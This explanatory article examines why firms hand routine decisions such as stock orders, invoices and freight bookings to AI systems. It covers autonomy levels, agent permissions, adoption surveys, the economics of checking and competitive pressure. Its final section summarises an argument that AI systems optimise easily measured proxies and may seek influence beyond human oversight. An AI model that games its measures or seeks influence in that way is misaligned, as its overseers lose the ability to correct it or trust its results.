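# Why organisations hand routine decisions to cheap, fluent AI systems, and how those systems fail

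## What it means to give a decision to a machine

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions for an organisation or carries them out. Such systems order stock for shops, plan delivery routes, approve payments, judge insurance claims and change the settings of live computer networks. Some follow rules that a programmer wrote out in full. Others estimate an outcome, such as next week's sales, from past records. Newer ones use language models, which are trained on text and produce text in reply, including plans and commands for other software. An organisation delegates a decision when it lets such a system's output take effect without a person making that decision.

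Delegation is narrower than automation. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, applies the term "automation" to any function that a device or system performs independently and that a person used to perform. Warehouse robots meet that description even if a human buyer chose all the stock they handle. Delegation means handing over the choice itself, which an organisation can do a little at a time.

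### One purchase order, four arrangements

Suppose a warehouse supplies a chain of grocery shops with bottled water. The shops sell about 40 cases a day, the supplier needs five days to deliver, and the warehouse keeps 100 cases in reserve. Stock has fallen to 300 cases, so an order is due.

In the most cautious arrangement, the software only advises. It suggests ordering 400 cases, and a buyer weighs that figure against what she knows about the weather and the supplier, then enters her own order. If she is away, no order goes out.

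A firm can go further and let the software write each order, including the supplier, quantity and price, for the buyer to approve before it goes out. She still makes the decision, at least formally, but she now checks orders instead of writing them, and a few hundred may be waiting for her on a Monday morning.

Many firms would find that tedious and ask her to look only at exceptions. Suppose the software can send any order that costs less than £5,000 and is within 25% of the usual quantity, but must hold the rest for her. Delegation in the strict sense begins here, because most orders now go out without her seeing them. The manager who set the limits months earlier decided which orders she would see.

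Finally, the system can act alone. It sends every order, and the buyer finds out afterwards, if at all, from the delivery schedule or the invoice.

The difference shows when something goes wrong. Lawyers at the US firm Foley & Lardner, writing on the legal site Mondaq, begin their list of likely failures with software that misreads duplicated sales data and buys too much. Suppose the fault doubles the water order to 800 cases. A buyer who receives advice will probably notice, and a buyer who approves drafts will notice if she reads this one. Under the exceptions arrangement, the order stops because it exceeds the quantity limit, but a smaller fault that raised the order to 480 would pass. With no one watching, 800 cases arrive. The software is wrong equally often in all four arrangements, but they differ in how far the error gets before a person has a chance to stop it.

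Ordinary shoppers now face the same choices. In October 2026 Walmart announced that customers who let an AI system buy for them could set it a spending limit or insist on approving each purchase, and could withdraw its access at any time (CNA, *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*). Firms also move from one arrangement to another. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) describes a process in which people at first validate each of the system's proposals, the firm records their judgements, and the system gets more autonomy as that record grows. Metzger works for SAP, which sells such software.

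Engineers have used ladders like this one for almost half a century. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how a human operator and a computer could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale that bears their names has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer gives no help. Higher up, it offers a set of options, then a single suggestion, then carries out the suggestion if the person agrees. Above that, it acts unless the person objects within a set time. The draft water order, for example, would go out at noon unless the buyer cancelled it. Near the top, the computer acts first and reports afterwards, and at the top it acts and ignores the person.

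A single number describes a whole job only crudely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the job into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The warehouse might count stock and forecast demand with no human involvement, let the buyer choose the quantity, and then send her order automatically. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do, rather than just reducing their work. More automation need not mean less human control, although a single scale makes it look that way. A system that sends every order can still let the buyer set its limits, watch what it sends and cancel a mistake within the hour.

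### Rules, predictors and agents

The ladder describes how much a firm has handed over, but not what kind of software receives the decision. Evidence about one kind of software does not necessarily apply to another.

The oldest kind is the fixed rule. The warehouse's rule could be to order 400 cases whenever stock falls to 300. The trigger comes from simple arithmetic:

reorder point = daily sales × delivery time + reserve = 40 × 5 + 100 = 300 cases

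The program applies the rule every time, including in the week after the shops stop selling that brand. Anyone who can read the rule can work out why the program sent an order.

A learned predictor replaces the fixed 40 with an estimate. A developer supplies years of sales records along with dates, prices and weather, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a formula until its estimates fit those records closely. The formula might then forecast 61 cases for a hot Saturday. Software that scores insurance claims for fraud risk works in much the same way, but estimates a probability instead of a sales figure. Predictors handle only the kinds of input they were built for, so a sales forecaster cannot use an email in which the supplier explains that its bottling line has broken down.

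An agent, which is a language model connected to tools, can use that email. It works in a loop of observing, choosing an action and reading the result. An ordinary program runs the loop. It sends the model text containing the instruction ("keep bottled water in stock, and spend no more than £5,000 on an order"), a list of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns more text. If that text includes a request to use a tool, such as a query to the stock database, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model. On later rounds the agent may open the supplier's email, look up a second supplier's prices, fill in an order form and submit it. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message with no tool request, or when the program reaches its limit on rounds.

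The model itself produces only text. Its orders reach the supplier because its tools hold credentials, the passwords or digital keys that log them in to the purchasing system. Each login has permissions, which might let it read stock levels and create orders up to a certain value but not change a supplier's bank details. The £5,000 ceiling can therefore be set in the instruction, which the model will usually follow, or in the permissions, which the purchasing system enforces whatever the model has written. Walmart's scheme for shoppers' agents sets a limit of this sort by barring them from payment card data. Permissions also determine the agent's place on the ladder. An agent with a read-only login can only advise, but the same model with the same instruction starts to buy things once someone adds a tool that submits orders.

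Agents are unusually general because they take instructions in plain language. A firm that owned a sales forecaster and wanted help with invoices used to have to buy or commission a second program. Now it can describe the new job to an agent in a paragraph of English, and the agent can read emails, contracts and delivery notes that nobody has arranged into database fields. Much supply work consists of such material. Gieger and Metzger write that most supply chains still depend on fragmented systems, with people interpreting the output of one and acting on it in another. US figures suggest that new AI replaces old software as well as labour. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, gives national results from a Census Bureau survey in which 16.1 per cent of AI-using firms said that AI had replaced existing software or equipment,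 and 10.1 per cent said that it had replaced a task done by an employee. The survey covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't isolate the effect of agents.

An AI system can accept a job without being able to do it well. Josh Medow, who runs Mercury, a company that ships medical devices and samples, told the trade publication TechTarget that he had no plans to let AI handle something like a delayed flight from Boston to London on its own. That would mean finding other carriers, weighing options for the customer, and updating the customs broker and the recipient. An agent could attempt each step, but Medow doubts it has the judgement to coordinate them.

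### Why logistics is an early candidate

Logistics, the business of storing and moving goods, consists largely of decisions like the water order, few of which matter much on their own. Firms make the same decision thousands of times and record the results, such as whether the shelf ran empty or the lorry was late, which gives them data to learn from. Delay can also make a good decision useless, as when a buyer approves a sensible change of route three hours after the lorry has left. The attraction, according to Gieger and Metzger, is that a cycle of detecting a problem, deciding, acting and learning that once took days can now take minutes.

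Older kinds of software already handle the most structured parts of the work. Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder, a supply chain software company, told TechTarget that highly structured tasks such as loading and routing trucks can be automated reliably, but that agents do less well when conditions depart from what their makers planned for. PYMNTS's *Walmart Extends US Supply Chain Changes to Global Operations*, summarising a July 2025 company release, reports that predictive systems at a Walmart fresh food distribution centre in Coyol, Costa Rica, plan delivery routes and match orders to each shop's demand before the staff arrive. Agents extend automation to less structured work, where information arrives as messages and the next step depends on what they contain. The Foley & Lardner lawyers describe a change from tools that recommend actions to tools that place purchase orders, adjust reserve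 stock, pick carriers and redirect shipments, often with little or no human approval.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Official statistics reliably show how many businesses use AI for any purpose. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. The share was 37 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14 per cent in retail. The national figure had reached 22 per cent by the end of July, according to Tran's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Because large firms use AI more, the share of workers whose employer uses it is higher than the share of firms that do. The abstract of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper,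 reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment.

Comparisons with earlier years need care because the Census Bureau made its question much broader in November 2025, changing it from AI use "in producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts planned use at about 9 per cent of firms at the start of 2025, and actual use was about the same by the end of June. Some of the apparent doubling since then comes from the new question. Only about one business in ten responded to the Bureau's longer set of AI questions over the winter, although that was still some 117,000 businesses. Smaller surveys can be far more misleading. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs poll of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's own programme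 for small businesses, so they hardly represent small businesses in general. Even among the AI users in that group, only 18 per cent said they had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

None of this measures unattended decisions. The Census Bureau's closest question is how many tasks AI performed that employees used to do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71 per cent of the firms with any such tasks had only a small number. Some of those tasks may still need a person's approval. The survey probably also misses some delegation. A shop whose stock system has reordered by formula for twenty years may well answer that it uses no AI, even though nobody reads the orders before they go out.

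The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), and asked specifically about agents, which it defined as AI systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. "Scaling" means that use has gone beyond a pilot, so an organisation can be scaling an agent even if a person must approve its every action. McKinsey also asked whether organisations had worked out when a person should check the output. The answers show whether a policy exists, but not how many decisions go unchecked.

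Logistics decisions may suit machines very well, but both surveys found relatively little use of AI there. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press account of the McKinsey results, reports that 12 per cent of respondents were scaling agents in IT, 5 per cent in supply chain or inventory management and 3 per cent in manufacturing, so agents are most common around software work. Bonney and colleagues likewise found that firms were least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing. This is partly because the data sit in systems that do not connect, and older software already handles much of the routine work. Companies are also cautious. David Vallejo, who heads SAP's digital supply chain business, told TechTarget that they still want a person to approve decisions that involve several firms or affect promises to customers, while many lower-impact decisions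 can run without one.

Walmart is the usual example of unattended ordering at a large company, though its own statements better support the claim that its software redirects shipments than the claim that it buys stock. The Foley & Lardner lawyers state that Walmart uses agents for both, calling the buying "autonomous inventory replenishment". Walmart's July 2025 release describes Self-Healing Inventory, a system in use in Mexico City that automatically reroutes supplies when too much stock builds up, and credits it with savings of more than $55 million. The release lists "self-healing inventory and agentic AI" as two technologies, so the system may well be a predictor with rules attached and no language model. In *Technology*, Walmart writes that agents "help anticipate demand" and take part in work that runs from deciding where inventory sits to coordinating delivery. It does not mention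 who, if anyone, approves the results, and it describes many of its assistants as still on a path toward greater autonomy. The roughly $6 billion that Walmart has committed to the robotics firm Symbotic (CNA, *Walmart commits $6 billion to expand Symbotic deal*) pays for automation inside distribution centres and is not evidence that software chooses what to buy.

The same lawyers write that AI agents at Flexport, a freight forwarder that arranges transport for other firms' goods, autonomously manage approximately 40 per cent of its freight forwarding operations. They quote no statement by Flexport and do not define an operation, so the figure is a second-hand claim and a poor basis for estimating how much freight moves without human approval. It could mean that agents book 40 per cent of shipments with no person involved, which would be a very large act of delegation, or that they answer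 40 per cent of routine status queries, which would be a modest one.

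## How falling costs shift decisions from people to machines

Firms hand decisions to machines largely to save money. Machines have made many routine decisions very cheap to make, but wrong decisions can cost money later. Delegation therefore saves money overall only if any increase in the cost of mistakes is smaller than what the firm saves by using machines.

### The break-even loss

Take a firm that receives invoices and must decide whether to pay each one. Let h be the cost of having a clerk decide and a the cost of having a machine decide. The clerk gets a share e_h of the invoices wrong, the machine gets a share e_a wrong, and each error loses the firm an amount L. Over many invoices, the average cost of a decision is h + e_h·L with the clerk and a + e_a·L with the machine. Delegation is cheaper when

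a + e_a·L < h + e_h·L

If the machine errs more often than the clerk, this gives an upper limit on the loss:

L < (h − a) / (e_a − e_h)

Suppose a clerk's time costs $4 per invoice and the machine costs five cents. The clerk errs on 2 per cent of invoices and the machine on 4 per cent. Delegating an invoice then saves $3.95 but raises the chance of a mistake by 2 percentage points, so the firm breaks even when a mistake costs $3.95 / 0.02, or about $198. It saves money by delegating invoices on which a mistake would cost less than that, and loses money on those where a mistake would cost more, even though the machine costs one eightieth as much to run.

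Further price cuts barely raise the limit, which would reach only $200 even if the machine were free. Cutting the machine's error rate from 4 to 3 per cent would double the limit to $395, and at 2 per cent there would be no limit. Once the machine costs far less than the person, the limit depends almost entirely on the gap between their error rates. Such a firm has little reason to delegate more when a supplier halves its prices, but good reason to measure the machine's error rate on the firm's own invoices.

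The rule leaves out the cost of setting up the machine. A firm that spends $50,000 on setup and handles 20,000 invoices in the first year adds $2.50 to the cost of each one, which lowers that year's limit to about $73. The rule also uses the same L for the clerk and the machine, which assumes that their mistakes are equally expensive. But a clerk who misreads a digit and a machine that pays the same invoice 300 times cause very different losses.

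### When checking pays

The firm can also let the machine decide and pay someone to look over the result. Say a reviewer costs v per invoice and catches a share q of the machine's errors in time to prevent the loss. Each review then saves q·e_a·L on average, so it pays only when

v < q·e_a·L

Suppose a review costs $1 and catches 60 per cent of errors. A machine with a 4 per cent error rate makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 invoices. Reviewing all the invoices costs $1,000 and catches 24 of those mistakes, which is about $42 per mistake caught. Checking is worth the money if a mistake costs more than that. The table gives the average cost per invoice, including the cost of errors.

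| Loss per error | Clerk decides | Machine, unchecked | Machine, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $4.40 | $0.85 | $1.37 |
| $100 | $6.00 | $4.05 | $2.65 |
| $1,000 | $24.00 | $40.05 | $17.05 |

The clerk is never the cheapest option here, because the machine and reviewer together get 1.6 per cent of decisions wrong, while the clerk alone gets 2 per cent wrong. That result depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer caught only 30 per cent of the machine's errors, 2.8 per cent of decisions would be wrong, and the clerk would again be cheapest for losses above about $369.

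Now suppose the supplier improves the machine until it errs on only 0.5 per cent of invoices. The same 1,000 invoices now contain five mistakes, and the reviewer catches three. The reviews still cost $1,000, so each mistake caught costs about $333. A manager who checks the reviewer's log will see mostly approvals and may reasonably question the expense. If a mistake costs the firm $100 on average, the manager is right to stop the reviews.

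However, the firm has to estimate that average from its own records. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 errors lose $100 each, and the other sends $1 million to a fraudster. The true average loss is about $1,100, which makes each $1 review worth $3.30. But a firm with 20,000 invoices a year and a 0.5 per cent error rate sees only about 100 errors a year, and in nine years out of ten none of them will be the large one. In those years, the firm will estimate the average loss at $100 and stop checking. The $1 million error is a tail loss, one so rare and so large that ordinary averages hide it. At the original 4 per cent error rate, the same mistake would have led the firm to delegate, since $100 is below the $198 limit and $1,100 is above it.

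A firm can set a different policy for invoices that involve large payments, new suppliers or changed bank details, where errors are more likely or more expensive, and send only those to a reviewer. Showing a buyer only unusual orders follows the same reasoning, and it works as long as the expensive mistakes look unusual.

### When the worker decides how much to check

The discussion so far has assumed that the firm chooses the arrangement and bears all the costs. In many workplaces, though, an employee decides whether to use the machine and how carefully to read its output, while the employer bears most of the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation mathematically.

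The worker in the model makes two choices. One is d, the probability of giving a task to the AI, and the other is s, the effort spent checking the result. Both run from 0 to 1. The worker succeeds at a task with probability p_w and the AI with probability p_a. Checking finds an AI error with probability φ(s), which rises with effort, and a worker who finds an error does the task again by hand. The chance that the task ends in success is

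success = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

The first term covers tasks that the worker does alone and the second covers tasks that the AI gets right. The third covers tasks that the AI gets wrong, where the worker notices and then does the job properly. The cost has a similar structure:

cost = (1 − d)·C_w + d·[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·C_w]

Here C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a the cost of running the AI and C_v(s) the cost of checking. The worker gains from success, loses from failure and bears the whole cost. The employer's gains and losses are usually larger, but it bears only a fraction of the worker's effort.

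Workers differ in two abilities. Efficiency determines how much effort they need to do the task by hand, and verification reliability determines how many errors they find for a given effort. In the default example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent, and the AI costs nothing to run. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure. The employer gains 14 or loses 12, and counts 30 per cent of the worker's effort. At an efficiency of 0.5, the effort of doing the task by hand reduces the worker's payoff by 2.5.

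Working by hand therefore gives the worker 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. Unchecked delegation gives 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so the worker prefers it, but it lowers the employer's value from 6.75 to 4.9. The last two rows below show the results for workers who check as much as suits them.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Value to worker | Value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
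| Delegates, no checking | 65% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates and checks, reliability 0.25 | 69% | 3.17 | 5.81 |
| Delegates and checks, reliability 0.5 | 76% | 3.55 | 7.34 |

The conflict arises because the worker and the employer have different stakes in the outcome. Delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker, who therefore loses 1.4 by delegating but saves 2.5 in effort. The same difference is worth 26 to the employer, who loses 2.6 and gains only 0.75 from the effort saved. Delegating is therefore in the worker's interest but not the employer's, even though neither has misjudged the machine.

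At this efficiency, the worker leaves AI output entirely unchecked only if verification reliability is below about 0.18. Above that, checking is worth the worker's effort, but the employer does better than with manual work only once reliability passes about 0.37. Between these two values, the worker checks and the employer is still worse off, which a manager who only confirmed that checking took place would miss.

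Small differences between workers can also lead to large differences in behaviour. Among poor checkers, those with efficiency just below 0.72 delegate everything, while those just above it do everything by hand. A worker at the boundary is indifferent, but the employer gets 4.9 if that worker delegates and 7.08 if they work by hand. Improving the AI moves the boundary, which can leave the employer worse off. If the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent, a poor checker with efficiency 0.8 switches from manual work to unchecked delegation, and the value to the employer drops from 7.2 to 6.2.

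Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to show what can happen, rather than estimating them from a workplace. The switch is sharp partly because the worker's utility is linear in d, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. When they added a penalty that grows faster as workers delegate more, some workers delegated only part of their tasks and the switch became smoother, though workers still delegated more than was best for their employers.

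Huang and colleagues applied the model to data from one clinician, who diagnosed 38 chest X-ray cases both with and without AI. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 per cent of cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 39.5 per cent of cases and took about a third less time. The drop in accuracy amounts to only two cases, though it resembles the trade of accuracy for effort that the model describes. The fitted model implied that this clinician would do best working without the AI. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a way to turn workplace records into parameters, and do not claim that it tests the theory.

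### The argument that checking will fall behind

In the invoice example, the machine costs five cents and the reviewer $1, so the reviewer accounts for 95 per cent of the running cost of checked delegation. A firm can therefore save little more unless it cuts the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. It argues that machines will keep getting cheaper while checking remains tied to human time, so a growing share of machine work will be too expensive to verify.

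They write the two costs, in simplified words, as

cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known / expert's experience

Each doubling of computing power halves the cost of automating any task, but leaves the cost of verifying it unchanged because verification doesn't use computing power. If a task costs $2 to automate and $6 to verify today, after three doublings it will cost 25 cents to automate and still $6 to verify.

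The time until the outcome is known varies widely between tasks. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the software that translates the code rejects it. An investor in young companies may wait years to find out whether a decision was good, and remains answerable for it throughout. Experienced people can often predict an outcome early, but such experts are scarce and expensive, and their wages may rise faster than their speed. Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to become scarcer as machines take over the junior work that provides it.

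The paper treats a task as worth automating if the machine costs less than a person's wage, and as worth verifying if checking it costs less than the limit set by the task's value. Its "measurability gap" is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share worth verifying. When the gap is positive, firms can profitably automate some work that they cannot afford to check, and competition gives them a reason to do so.

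This argument has some merit. The first widely used AI products generated chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds, and Catalini and colleagues cite this pattern as support. A delivery plan for the coming quarter takes much longer to judge.

But the paper assumes the form of both formulas and doesn't fit either curve to observed costs. The gap widens largely because one formula includes computing power and the other doesn't. The measured results the paper cites come from other researchers and mostly concern related questions. One of these results, a 16 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, bears on the supply of future experts but doesn't measure the cost of checking.

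Part of the gap between execution and verification also comes from how Catalini and colleagues define the terms. Once a machine can do a check, such as an automatic test of a piece of software, they reclassify it as execution. "Verification" then covers only the checks that still need people, so it is bound to look slow. A firm that replaces half an hour of reading with an automatic test has still made checking cheaper. They accept that better monitoring tools could narrow the gap, but they are much more doubtful about having AI systems check one another, since systems built in similar ways may overlook the same mistakes.

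### What has happened to prices

The first of the two costs is at least partly observable. Suppliers of language models charge by the token, which is a word or part of one, with separate rates for the text a model reads and the text it writes. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the development of AI, followed the cheapest model able to reach a fixed score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports their finding that the price per token for a given score fell by a factor of between nine and nine hundred a year, depending on the score.

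A firm's bill may not fall nearly as fast as such figures suggest, because it also depends on the number of tokens, and newer models often write long passages of reasoning before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens used to run an entire benchmark. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly five to ten a year among the models that offered the best value. For software engineering tasks, which most resemble the work of agents, there were too few data to establish that the price fell at all.

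Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen even as prices fall. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best score costs ten times as much as before. A firm satisfied with last year's quality pays much less, while one that always wants the best model may well pay more.

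Zhu instead measured how fast prices fell across the whole range of models on sale. The list price of any particular model fell by only about 7 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. After adjustment for quality, the price per token fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 per cent. That entire fall came from new models that offered more for a similar price, and the adjusted price did not clearly fall between January and July 2026. These are list prices, so the prices large customers paid after discounts may have changed differently.

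A firm that keeps its invoice system on the same model will therefore benefit little from falling prices. It has to switch models to get the saving, and then measure the new model's error rate.

After adjusting for quality, Zhu could not establish any decline in the price of a completed task. This finding is weak and does not show that prices held steady, because the token counts came from a single round of measurement in the summer of 2026 and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months as well. Emberson and Roodman, using a broader set of the best-value models, estimated that the cost of completing tasks had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu states that the newer data cannot test their estimate.

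When an agent works on a job, the model rereads the agent's whole record on every round, so the number of tokens it reads grows with the square of the number of rounds, as *The Harness Effect* (2026) shows. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens in a ten-round job and 210,000 in a twenty-round job, nearly four times as many. Suppliers often charge about a tenth of the normal rate for text that the model has recently read, which reduces the added cost but doesn't eliminate it. Costs are also hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that token use on programming tasks varied widely, even between repeated runs, and that runs that used more tokens were not more likely to succeed.

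The five cents in the invoice example is realistic for some systems and far too low for others. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) compared agents on data tasks at list prices from October 2026. A basic run cost 5.5 cents per task with the model GLM and $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about 150 times as much. At $8.46 per invoice, the machine costs more than the $4 clerk, so delegation saves money only if the machine makes fewer mistakes and those mistakes are expensive enough. If the machine made mistakes on 1 per cent of invoices and the clerk on 2 per cent, each mistake would have to cost more than $446 for delegation to save money.

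### What has happened to checking

Evidence on the second cost is scarcer, and the best of it comes from programming, where firms keep detailed records of who wrote and who checked each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is added. The study's data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

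The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among developers active for at least three months, monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 each in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI accounted for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using developers whose AI use had not changed to account for other changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached by April. Two other methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though the researchers argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase. The changes also did not get smaller, as they would have if developers had simply split their work into more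 pieces.

One company's spending on its main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then it was spending roughly $19 per pull request, more than ten times as much as in July 2025. Whatever was happening to token prices, the cost per pull request rose because developers used the tool so much more heavily.

Human review did not keep pace with the growth in code changes. The company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice the load. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. These figures imply that people reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers also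 left written comments on a smaller share of changes, down from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment held steady at about half.

It is hard to say whether the company made a mistake. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. If AI-written code is no worse than earlier code, the checking rule supports fewer human reviews. But developers mostly reverse changes when someone notices a fault quickly. The reversal rate would not reflect a security hole that nobody had yet found, or code that becomes steadily harder to maintain, so a company that judged its reviews by that rate alone would be averaging only the small losses. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on tool spending and a great deal of new code, so its gains probably exceed what most firms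 should expect.

Evidence from public code is mixed on how often AI-assisted work goes unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that showed some. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors accounted for most of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also studied open-source projects and found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little stake in the code had these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

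## Why competition can push delegation further than anyone wants

The cost comparison so far has left out competition. A firm with rivals must also consider what happens to its sales if they delegate and it doesn't. This pressure can lead every firm in a market to delegate more than any of them would choose if they could decide together.

### Two firms that share a port

Suppose two freight companies, A and B, send lorries through the same port. Each can pay staff to approve every booking or let software book loading slots unchecked. Delegating saves a firm $3 million a year and lets it quote faster, which takes $2 million of profit from the other firm if that firm still books by hand. But the software's failures cost the firm that uses it an average of $2 million a year, and cost the other firm the same amount, because wrongly booked lorries block the loading bays that both firms need.

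If only A delegates, A gains 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, while B loses 2 in sales and 2 from blocked bays. If both delegate, neither takes sales from the other, and each gets 3 − 2 − 2 = −1. The table gives the results for A and B in millions of dollars. The last column shows the results if a firm that delegates must also pay the other for the blocked bays.

| Choices | No compensation (A, B) | With compensation (A, B) |
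|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A delegates | 3, −4 | 1, −2 |
| Only B delegates | −4, 3 | −2, 1 |
| Both delegate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Without compensation, A does better by delegating, whatever B does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if B is careful, and −1 instead of −4 if B delegates. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and each loses $1 million a year, even though both know the costs exactly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

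Requiring the firms to compensate each other would not stop them delegating. A firm that delegates alone would still earn $1 million rather than nothing, and if its rival delegates too, it would lose $1 million rather than $2 million. Both therefore delegate, and their payments to each other cancel out. Each still has a reason to delegate because it can win sales from the other. Those sales add nothing to the two firms' combined profit, but to A they are worth as much as a real saving. A would stop delegating only if it had to hand back the profit from the customers it won, or pay more than $1 million on top of the compensation. Courts don't normally make a firm pay its rival for winning customers.

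Without compensation, the trap exists when

own failures − captured sales < saving < own failures + damage to the other firm

Here that gives 0 < 3 < 4. If better software halved both kinds of damage, the upper limit would fall to 2. Both firms would then gain by delegating, so competition would push them towards something they both want.

The example leaves out the customers, who may benefit from faster quotes. If those quotes are worth more to them than the $2 million the firms lose between them, delegation is still worthwhile overall. The example also has the firms choose only once. Suppose instead that each firm promises to stay careful for as long as the other does. Breaking the promise gains a firm $3 million this year but loses it $1 million in every later year, so a firm will keep the promise if it values next year's money at 75 per cent or more of this year's.

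Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain in *The AI Layoff Trap* why such promises may not last. Firms cannot easily verify how much their rivals have automated, and the more firms there are, the harder it is to catch one that cheats. Much of the investment in automation is also irreversible, so punishing a firm later doesn't undo it.

Their own model concerns a different harm, the lost spending of workers whom firms replace. If a worker earns 100 and a machine does the same job for 30, replacing the worker saves the firm 70. In their illustrative case, the worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. With seven equal firms, the firm that replaced the worker bears only 5 of that loss.

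Each further task is harder to automate, so firms stop at some point. With one plausible setting for that difficulty, the model's formulas imply that a monopolist would automate 35 per cent of its tasks, each of two firms 52.5 per cent and each of seven firms 65 per cent. In all three cases, combined profit would be highest at 35 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that if AI only cut costs, a tax equal to the harm each firm does to the others would bring automation back to that level. If AI also raises output, a firm can take market share by automating more than its rivals, and the tax is too small, for the same reason that compensation fails at the port. They chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and the model doesn't cover losses from software that fails.

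### Four arguments about where competition leads

Four earlier works apply this kind of reasoning to the whole economy. They are mainly about AI systems far more capable than today's, and the worst outcomes they describe include human extinction. Explaining how firms delegate routine decisions requires only the weaker claim that they hand over more of them to AI than they would if they chose jointly.

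Part of the problem is that competition favours goals that are easy to measure. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), argues that trial and error works only for goals that people can measure quickly. A police force can experiment with ways to reduce reported crime, for instance, but reported crime also falls when victims stop reporting it. Machine learning lets organisations try many more strategies, which widens the advantage of measurable goals. A support department that judges its software by the number of enquiries closed will get more closed enquiries, whether or not customers get help.

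Christiano expects people to notice such problems and improve their measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to follow. Some states may try to slow the process, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. His argument assumes that nobody has found a reliable way to make AI systems try to do what their users intend, and that people will eventually correct their measures too slowly. He also describes systems that seek influence for its own sake, but his point about measurement doesn't depend on them.

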